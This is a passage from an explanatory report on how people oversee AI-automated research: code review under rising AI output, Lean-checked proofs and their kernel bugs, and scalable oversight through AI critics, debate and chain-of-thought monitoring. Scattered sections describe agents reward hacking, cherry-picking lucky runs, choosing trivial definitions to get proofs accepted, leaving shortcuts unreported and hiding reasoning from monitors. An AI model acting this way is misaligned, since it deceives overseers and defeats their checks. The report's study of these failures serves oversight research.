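Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because its measure of success is unusually objective, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic cautions that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure, and that it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Still, the good results on unseen tests suggest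 that the parts of safety research with several sound measures may not be much worse off than capability research.

Using AI to check the safety work doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Lermen points out, a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is trying to produce. After the April study, Anthropic called for evaluations that agents can't tamper with and for people to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. Wen and colleagues could still understand those methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect checking methods to become harder if training rewards only the outcome.

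## What human review catches when agents produce most of the work

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, anyone who read the agents' methods could spot shortcuts that the scores did not show. Reading other people's work is still the usual check in software, the field with the best evidence about this kind of review. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed changes with a short description. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, the author *merges* the changes into the codebase.

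### What review does besides finding bugs

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists the aims of code review as finding defects, improving code, passing on knowledge, keeping a team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), as cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change. A reviewer who overcomes that difficulty learns how a colleague's part of the project works. An automated reviewer could find every bug without any person learning how the code works.

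Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. Of those who answered, 62% agreed that review now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase. One developer had built a review agent but was reluctant to let it run unattended, because reviewing was their main way of finding out what was happening in the product.

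Most respondents (71%) said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. People are still useful there, because a change can do what its author asked and still harm the product. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way people view their mail 99% of the time. The team noticed only after merging it.

Reviewers also depend on authors who can answer questions. Almost half (49%) said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. But 47% said change descriptions now lacked needed context less often, and 20% said more often. Agents probably write fuller descriptions than hurried programmers did, so a change can have a better description even when its author understands it less. These are self-reports, and only 9% of the people invited took part.

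### How much people still read

Some AI researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI barely looks at it, and thinks researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that they now have no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read the first one's output, although "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to agents. These remarks don't show what is typical, because people who rely heavily on agents are the most likely to make them.

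Bodkin and colleagues looked for broader evidence in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with October 2025 to June 2026. The data covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The median amount of code submitted by 337 regular contributors rose by 183%, and by 202% among contributors with detectable AI use.

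| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, presumably with automation. Their review rate fell much less, to about 40%, in repositories that were active throughout, so much of the drop came from newer projects. The gap between the first two rows disappears when larger teams get more weight. The first row must include some AI-written code, because many AI tools leave no trace.

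The clearest change is in review comments, measured only on pull requests that a person reviewed. By June 2026, reviewers left 46% as many comments per line as in early 2024 where no AI use was detected, and 36% as many where it was. But most of that fall came from pull requests getting longer. Calculated from the monthly totals, comments per reviewed pull request fell only about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026, while the average length rose from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Reviewers apparently treat a pull request as one job, so they don't add comments as pull requests get longer.

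Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read every line and find nothing to say, discuss the change in a chat, or leave minor points to an automated reviewer. Better code needs fewer comments, and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. The figures are consistent with people paying less attention, but they can't show whether anyone understood the code in either period. Private work inside AI companies may also differ.

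*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that gave researchers access to its internal records. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

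The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went without human review. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

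However, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make it unlikely that the company was merging large amounts of obviously broken code, and He and colleagues take them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little to quality, or the automated reviewers made up for its loss.

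But a team reverses a change only when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. Nobody would have reversed the new data in the two-point example, because the benchmark score had gone up. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They also found that AI-labelled pull requests got about 9% more human comments than the same author's other work in the same month, after adjusting for size. So reviewers weren't ignoring AI-written code as such, but they had far more to review.

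### Eight times the output with the same reviewers

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen eightfold since 2024, which suggests how much reviewers may have to read. *RSI Is the New AGI* measures the rise from early 2023 instead, but this makes little difference because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is already what limits the company's pace.

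Suppose a team merges 4,000 lines a week and spends 20 hours reviewing them, or 18 seconds per line. If its output grows eightfold and its review hours stay the same, it has 2.25 seconds per line. Restoring 18 seconds per line would take 160 hours of reviewing a week, which is full-time work for four people. Even with tools that let reviewers read twice as fast, they would have the equivalent of only a quarter of the original time per line.

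Suppose a team's agents propose 800 changes a week, 80 of them faulty, and its reviewers can read 100 carefully. The reviewers can skim every change, carefully read a random 100, or carefully read the 100 that look riskiest. Careful reading finds 80% of the faults in the changes reviewers read. Half of all faults are fairly visible, such as a deleted test, and skimming finds half of those but none of the subtler ones. A risk score picks out 100 changes that contain half of all the faults.

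| Approach | Faults caught, out of 80 | What it misses | Chance of catching a subtle fault hidden in a change that looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 800 | 20 | Anything that takes thought to see | 0% |
| Read a random 100 | 8 | Most faults of every kind | 10% |
| Read the riskiest 100 | 32 | Faults in changes that look safe | 0% |
| Read the riskiest 75 and a random 25 of the rest | About 25 | Most faults in changes that look safe | About 3% |

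Ranking by risk catches the most accidental faults if the risk score works. Random reading catches the fewest, but it is the only way to estimate how many faults are in the changes that nobody else reads carefully. In 13 weeks, the mixed approach would cover 325 such changes and find about 18 faults. If the team found 40, it would know that its risk score was failing. That knowledge is probably worth catching about seven fewer faults a week.

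The risk of a change may be getting harder to score well. Reviewers used to check a change less closely when it came from a colleague with a strong record. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get, because nobody can tell how closely the author looked at it. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

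None of these approaches would have been reliable in the two-point example. A score based on consequences would have ranked the new data near the top, since the company was about to use it in its largest training run. But someone who spent a week reading that data would still not have known where the test questions came from.

### When a clear summary feels like understanding

Reviewers with too little time tend to rely on summaries, and a good summary can make them feel they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) call mistaken beliefs about one's own understanding *illusions of understanding* and describe three kinds that AI tools may encourage in science.

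People with an *illusion of explanatory depth* think they understand something more deeply than they do. The manager in the two-point example could have repeated every sentence of the agent's summary, but could not have predicted how removing the students' website from the data would affect the score. An *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that research has covered all the testable hypotheses when it has covered only those that suit AI tools. A researcher might read reports of forty experiments and conclude that agents had tried everything plausible, when all forty varied settings that were easy to change. An *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, although its training data and developers have given it one.

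Messeri and Crockett present an argument without new experiments, and they wrote before agents could do much research. But they cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when their workload was high or the task was difficult, and an overloaded reviewer faces both. They also expect the problem to persist as the tools improve, because people will trust a more convincing collaborator more. But not everyone is under an illusion, since 46% of the developers who answered a question about relying on AI for review worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

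One person's mistaken confidence can spread once it is recorded as an approval. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the handoff to a human reviewer is the most plausible point at which an unchecked result could come to look human-verified. If the record contains only "accept" or "reject", an approval given without checking looks the same as a careful one. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests got an approval with no comment, and the approvals alone can't show which of those someone had read. In the two-point example, the next team would see that a manager had approved the data and would have less reason to check it than if nobody had approved it.

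The remedy may be as simple as having reviewers write down what they examined. A note such as "I read the summary and the safety results but not the list of data sources" takes a few seconds to write, and would have shown the next team what still needed checking. The manager would also be slightly embarrassed to write it before a large training run, and so might look at the list.

Reviewers can also examine the wrong thing. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because different internal faults could produce the same visible symptom. It made progress again once the feedback also drew on the code. In research, the visible output is often the final score.

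### What a reviewer needs to see

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, distinguishes two kinds of research. *Destination-focused* research has a defined end point, such as a program that passes its tests, so a reviewer can at least check whether the agent reached it. *Direction-focused* research follows a hunch with no known end point, so reviewers also have to judge the route. The agenda says that tools for supervising the second kind barely exist. Most of the information it proposes showing reviewers would be useful for both kinds.

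Reviewers need to know the main decisions and the reasons for them. The agent in the two-point example decided to reword the exercises, which seemed like tidying but defeated the filter for leaked questions. If the summary had included that decision, someone on the evaluation team might have recognized the danger.

Reviewers also need to know what the agent tried and abandoned. Some of Anthropic's agents raised their scores by luck, training a model many times and keeping the best result. An agent that tries 20 equally good data mixtures and reports only the highest-scoring one can mislead a reviewer in the same way. Retesting the same model would not expose the error, because the luck was in the training. The reviewer would need to know about the other 19 attempts. A list of untried approaches is also useful, especially if it separates those the agent rejected from those it ran out of time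 for.

The agent should report shortcuts, such as a test it skipped or an answer it assumed. An agent that took a shortcut to get a better score has a reason not to report it, so software should take facts like the number of runs and the tests completed directly from the logs. Reviewers can then trace one or two of the agent's other statements back to the raw records.

Finally, a reviewer should be able to follow the connection between the goal and the result. In the two-point example, the company wanted a model that was better at science, and the evidence was a higher score on 1,000 questions. A reviewer who sees the goal and the evidence side by side can ask whether the new model would also do better on other questions, even without knowing anything about the website.

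Outsiders rarely get this much. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Inside a company, the records usually exist, but it is hard to turn thousands of pages into something a person can use. Respondents to the developer survey most often named two measures as helpful: having authors review their own changes before submitting them, and giving reviewers more context on what a change was for. They were judging from experience, and nobody tested whether either measure let fewer errors through.

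### Measuring what review misses

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and several would help an organization measure how well its review works. Software could record how researchers divide their time, which would supply the reviewing hours for the calculation above. Surveys after major decisions could ask what the AI contributed and how people checked it. A list of the actions agents may take without approval would show where there is no human review. Companies could also count real attempts by agents to subvert research, and run *red-teaming* experiments, in which they instruct an agent to sabotage a copy of the research environment and measure how often their safeguards catch it.

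The metric that comes closest to measuring what human review catches is the *oversight effectiveness retrospective*, which looks back at defects in AI-produced work. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and records of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would note what kind of human review took place, how much AI helped with it, and any defects. For each defect, it would record how serious it was and whether someone found it during review, after review but before use, or once the work was in use.

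Undiscovered defects make human review look more effective than it is. Suppose reviewers found 30 defects in a sample and 10 more came to light later. The reviewers caught 75% of the known defects, but if another 10 are still undiscovered, they caught only 60% of the total. The gap may be larger for AI-written work, since Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors.

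Comparing careful review with light review is also tricky, because teams tend to send their hardest changes to their most careful reviewers. Those changes may have more defects later even if the review was excellent. A company could avoid this problem by choosing the depth of review at random for some low-stakes changes and comparing how many defects later appear in each group.

Chan and colleagues rate these retrospectives as the most laborious of their oversight metrics. People can usually agree on what counts as a bug in a program, but they may disagree about whether a scientific analysis is flawed, and a flaw may take years to appear. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and that a company can't use them to tell when automation has gone too far. This is one reason they would rather test people's understanding directly.

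Still, retrospectives are the only metric on the list that counts the ordinary mistakes that got past real reviewers. They will undercount those mistakes if a company investigates only work that later caused trouble. The two-point gain might never have caused trouble, so a retrospective would find it only if the company also picked a few apparent successes at random and had someone rework them from the raw data.

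## What computer-checked proof settles without anyone reading it all

In mathematics, a computer can do the close checking that reviewers of AI-written code no longer have time for. Mathematicians can *formalize* a proof by rewriting it in a language so precise that a program can check every step. Most recent AI-written proofs use a language called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice a whole number, so if *a* and *b* are even, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some whole numbers *m* and *n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is also twice a whole number. To check this, Lean needs the definition of "even" and a proof of the rule that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is in its main library, Mathlib. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the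 axioms, the definitions, and theorems it has already checked.

A human referee who judged each of 30,000 theorems correctly 99.99% of the time would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. Anyone who relies on a checked proof therefore has to trust only the kernel, the axioms, and the statement of the theorem with its definitions.

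Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most of mathematics needs only three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list matters. The security company found a bug that made Lean's compiled code cut up text incorrectly, and used it to "prove" that an empty piece of text was not empty. This is a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean marked the short proof as correct, but the proof's list of axioms had a fourth entry, showing that it relied on the compiler.

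Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. A second checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a slightly old version had an unrelated bug, so the false proof passed both. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will almost never fail together on an ordinary proof, but someone searching for weaknesses may find a false proof that both accept.

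After this incident, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used AI to find several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda caught all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra checkers. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that rules out programming mistakes in its checking code. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people used this checker in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

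### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took about a year to fix.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a version of Wiles's proof in 11 days, and Anthropic published the result in September. The formal proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

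The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that gives each theorem its own *card* in a shared graph. An agent that can't prove a card directly can split it into smaller statements, prove the card assuming those are true, and leave them for other agents to prove. The graph shows which cards are still unproved, so no agent has to remember the state of the whole project. Each proof also has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work.

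Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote none of the mathematics. Agents usually checked each other's statements before any agent tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. In most research, a mistaken approval can let an error into the final result. Here it could only have wasted time, because no agent can prove a false lemma unless the proof checker is faulty.

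At about 10 pm on 17 August, the platform marked the theorem as proved. But the platform had checked each card separately, and two cards whose proofs assume each other can both pass such checks although neither is established. One agent told the project's readers that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every card the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after. That build would have failed if the theorem had depended on anything beyond the three standard axioms. Another tool confirmed that the theorem was the intended one, and nanoda accepted the proof.

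Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, also checked the proof. He describes the attempt in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. His own computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can check a formal proof in principle, but few people have a computer powerful enough to check this one.

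In November, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced another proof, one-seventh as long as the first, in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that they had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them. Anthropic told one lead agent to divide the problem among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a shared database. Each wrote proofs in its own copy of the code and submitted them to the main version, where an automatic grader checked them.

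People supplied more of the mathematics in the second run. They gave the agents the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions needed to state them all, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Comparing how long the two runs took therefore doesn't show how much faster the agents had become. But both runs relied on an accurate shared record of what remained to be proved, which is much easier to maintain than a shared understanding of the proof.

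### What a 15,000-page human proof had missed

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are for whole numbers. Their classification consists of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that this list is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Their work is an example of partitioned understanding, and Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* examines the roles that trust and consensus played in the proof.

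In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification, 43.1 million lines long. Its staff had directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems the work exposed in the published proof were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on a claim to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem was true anyway, and Axiom proved it another way.

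According to a Chinese news report by 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a team at Tsinghua University had already formalized part of the classification and found that two classic works used conflicting definitions. Each work may be sound by its own definitions, and the fault appears only when someone uses a result from one in the other, much like the unit error on *Mars Climate Orbiter*. 韩 adds that human readers tend to skip over or silently correct small slips in notation, whereas a formal proof must spell everything out.

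The classification was right despite these errors. Mathematicians had used it for decades, and a missing group would probably have caused problems in work that relied on it. A bad step in the proof of a true theorem causes no such problems, which may be why this error lasted forty years.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Nobody could prove it, so someone would probably notice the mistake.

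A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisor larger than itself. Every positive whole number fits that definition, so the conjecture has a one-line proof. For instance, 100 is 1 + 99. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, as would every additional checker, and the list of axioms would look normal. An agent rewarded for each accepted proof would have a reason to choose such a definition.

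People can rule this out for Fermat's Last Theorem in about a minute, because the statement is one line long and uses only basic definitions from Mathlib, which human experts have checked. Odd definitions elsewhere in the 13 million lines can't weaken the result, because the final statement doesn't depend on them.

The classification is harder to check. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out a group, the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a definition that is too broad would only make it easier to prove that every simple group is on the list. Mathematicians can test for overly broad definitions by proving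 that the defined groups have the properties they should. In a separate project, described in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) did this for 15 of the 26 sporadic groups. Specialists could also read the 5,600 lines, which are a tiny fraction of the proof.

A formal proof can also be correct but prove something other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In roughly 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had been checked could easily have assumed so.

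The written argument may differ from the formal one even when both reach the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. The formal proof still establishes its theorem, but someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that no program has checked.

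### Proof without understanding

The first Fermat proof offers readers little besides certainty. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess it, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in its proof files repeated one from another file word for word. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, although he also called it an extraordinary achievement.

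Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) argues for keeping human understanding central, because people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could put them to many new uses. He accepts that others may be happy to leave the understanding to AI too. Anthropic thinks a formal proof shouldn't replace a readable one, but may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven formalization experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) expect great benefits from formalizing mathematics well, and probably lasting damage from doing it badly.

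People overseeing research can often accept a computer-checked proof they can't read, but they need to understand the statement it proves. Suppose agents prove that a training method never makes a model less honest, as long as the training data meets five conditions. Nobody has to follow the proof, but somebody has to understand the conditions, check whether the data meets them, and decide whether the formal definition of "honest" matches what people mean by the word.

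### What experimental research can borrow

Software comes closest to mathematics because people can formally specify what a program should do. Breitner used AI to translate the new Lean checker into another programming language, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation followed the original method. Simpler automatic provers are practical for routine use. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that Amazon can run one a billion times a day as part of the security controls for its storage service. Even a modest specification can help. If the file format for *Mars Climate Orbiter* had required a unit beside every number, a program could have rejected the values given in pound-seconds.

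In data analysis, rerunning the analysis from the raw data is the closest equivalent to rechecking a proof, though the rerun inherits any faults in that data. Researchers can also *preregister* a study, recording the hypothesis, the measure and the analysis before they see the results. A program could then compare the final report with at least the more precise parts of the plan. For example, if an agent tests 20 data mixtures that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, at least one will look like an improvement 64% of the time. If the plan lists all 20, the agent can't report only the luckiest.

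In the two-point example, even if the company had proved its scoring code correct, recomputed the 73% from the raw answers and followed a preregistered plan, it would still have concluded that the new model was better at science. A program could have caught the error by enforcing a rule that training and test data must not share a source. But somebody would have had to think of the rule, and the agents would have had to record every source.

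A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms because that depends only on what is written down. Most experimental claims have no equivalent check because their truth depends on facts outside the written record. For example, whether a model is better at science depends on how it handles questions nobody has asked it yet, which no calculation on the existing answers can settle. Errors also spread more easily in experimental work. In the Fermat project, a false lemma would have blocked everything that depended on it until the agents replaced it, but a false experimental finding can become the starting point for ten more studies, all of which may run without revealing the error.

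## How AI reviewers, task decomposition and debate extend human judgment

When no calculation can settle a claim, somebody has to judge it, but the work behind it may be too long or difficult for one person to assess. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. Most of these methods assign part of the judging to other AI systems.

| Method | Input | Steps | Output |
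|---|---|---|---|
| AI review | A piece of work, or the record of how an agent did it | A second AI system looks for faults | A list of suspected faults, which may be empty |
| Decomposition | A question too large for one person to judge | People or AI systems split it into smaller questions, answer each one separately and combine the answers | An answer with reasons that people can check one at a time |
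| Debate | A question with two competing answers | Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and attack each other's reasoning | A verdict from a judge who is less capable than either of them |

### What AI reviewers catch

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer, Claude, on the past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that Claude would have stopped about a third of them from going live if it had reviewed every code change. That is a good result, because those bugs had got past the engineers who wrote the code and any checks in use at the time. But the sample contains only bugs that caused incidents, and the figure leaves out false alarms.

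False alarms can make a reviewer much less useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer flags a third of the faulty ones and 5% of the rest. It will raise about 7 real alarms and 49 false ones, so an engineer who investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong seven times out of eight.

A reviewer can also find every step correct and overlook that the work misses its purpose. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines this problem in AI answers to difficult science questions. A question may be meant to test whether a model can analyse an equation, but the model can skip the analysis and still get every step right by using bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain the answer. When an AI checker looked for incorrect steps, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts of this kind. AI judges that looked for shortcuts directly tended to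 miss them on problems beyond their own ability. They also applied different standards, with Claude and Gemini each flagging about 26% of the same 300 solutions and GPT-5.2 flagging 46%.

Whoever receives a critique must also decide whether to believe it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether the solutions were right. The judge heard either from the solver alone or from both the solver and a critic running on the same strong model. The critic helped with three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

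With the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself after receiving a critique, as people do when they rely on an automated aid. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a research group could run the same test before relying on an AI critic. It would need to know whether the critic can assess the work better than the recipient of the critique, and whether the recipient checks the critic's claims.

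An AI reviewer's ability to find a fault that lies between two parts depends mostly on the information it has. In the two-point example, a reviewer that read only the agent's summary could not have found the leaked questions. A reviewer with both the list of data sources and the origin of the test questions could have found them quickly. It might have commented that 70 of the questions came from a website in the training data, which would have helped the manager understand the project better. A review that produces no comments makes the manager more confident but doesn't improve their understanding.

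### Reading an agent's written reasoning

AI reviewers can also read an agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is probably the best way to tell an accident from reward hacking when the finished work would look the same. If the agent in the two-point example had reworded the exercises to get them past the filter, it might have written that down as its reason. If the effect was accidental, its reasoning, like its summary, would have shown no intent to evade the filter, and a monitor would have found nothing.

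In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could reveal reward hacking far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, could do the reading.

The method depends on not training the model to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's chief scientist explains in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it look better.

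Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons. Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning down, sometimes including complex, multistep tasks, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, had presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring.

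*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, concludes that monitoring works substantially less well on that model than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki describes Astra as significantly better aligned than Sol, so there may be less misbehaviour to catch. But the improvement in alignment is harder to confirm because OpenAI has relied heavily on the same monitoring to study how its models behave outside training. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to watch its internal agents. Pachocki hopes that combining a model's written reasoning with readings of its internal activity will make monitoring more reliable.

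### Splitting a question into pieces people can judge

People can divide a large piece of work until each piece is small enough to judge themselves, instead of asking an AI to judge the whole. The research organization Ought (2018) studied a demanding version of this called *factored cognition*, asking whether difficult questions could go to individual workers "who don't know the big picture". Each piece therefore has to be self-contained. For example, someone should be able to solve one piece of a physics problem without ever having seen the problem itself.

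*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. Each participant spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. According to Ought (2018), the software enforced the time limit but otherwise let participants organize the work as they liked. Ten minutes was seldom long enough to both understand the whole task and add something useful. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

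One participant said they sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent all ten minutes reading it. The work went best when an earlier participant had left a well-defined job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer could write without understanding the rest of the problem. Debugging was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

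The organizers couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had held people back, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method could work. But the participant's contrast between a test for prime numbers and a bug is useful. The test is easy to describe in a sentence, and anyone can check whether it works. A bug is a mismatch between what a program does and what it should do, so someone who sees only one of these can't recognize it.

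Ought later had more success with judging arguments than with solving problems. In Ought (2020), participants assessed arguments for claims about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and not the review itself. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Splitting the arguments into one or two levels of supporting steps improved accuracy, because participants could spot some of the implausible steps behind false claims.

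Decomposition can catch a fault in how parts combine only if one of the smaller questions covers it. In the two-point example, "Is the new model better at science?" might have been split into "Is the data clean?", "Did the training run properly?" and "Is the score repeatable?" By the teams' own criteria, the answer to all three was yes. Someone would have had to add, "Do the test and the training data share a source?" A project with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Agents could perhaps check every pair overnight, which no human team would attempt, but larger combinations soon become too numerous even for them.

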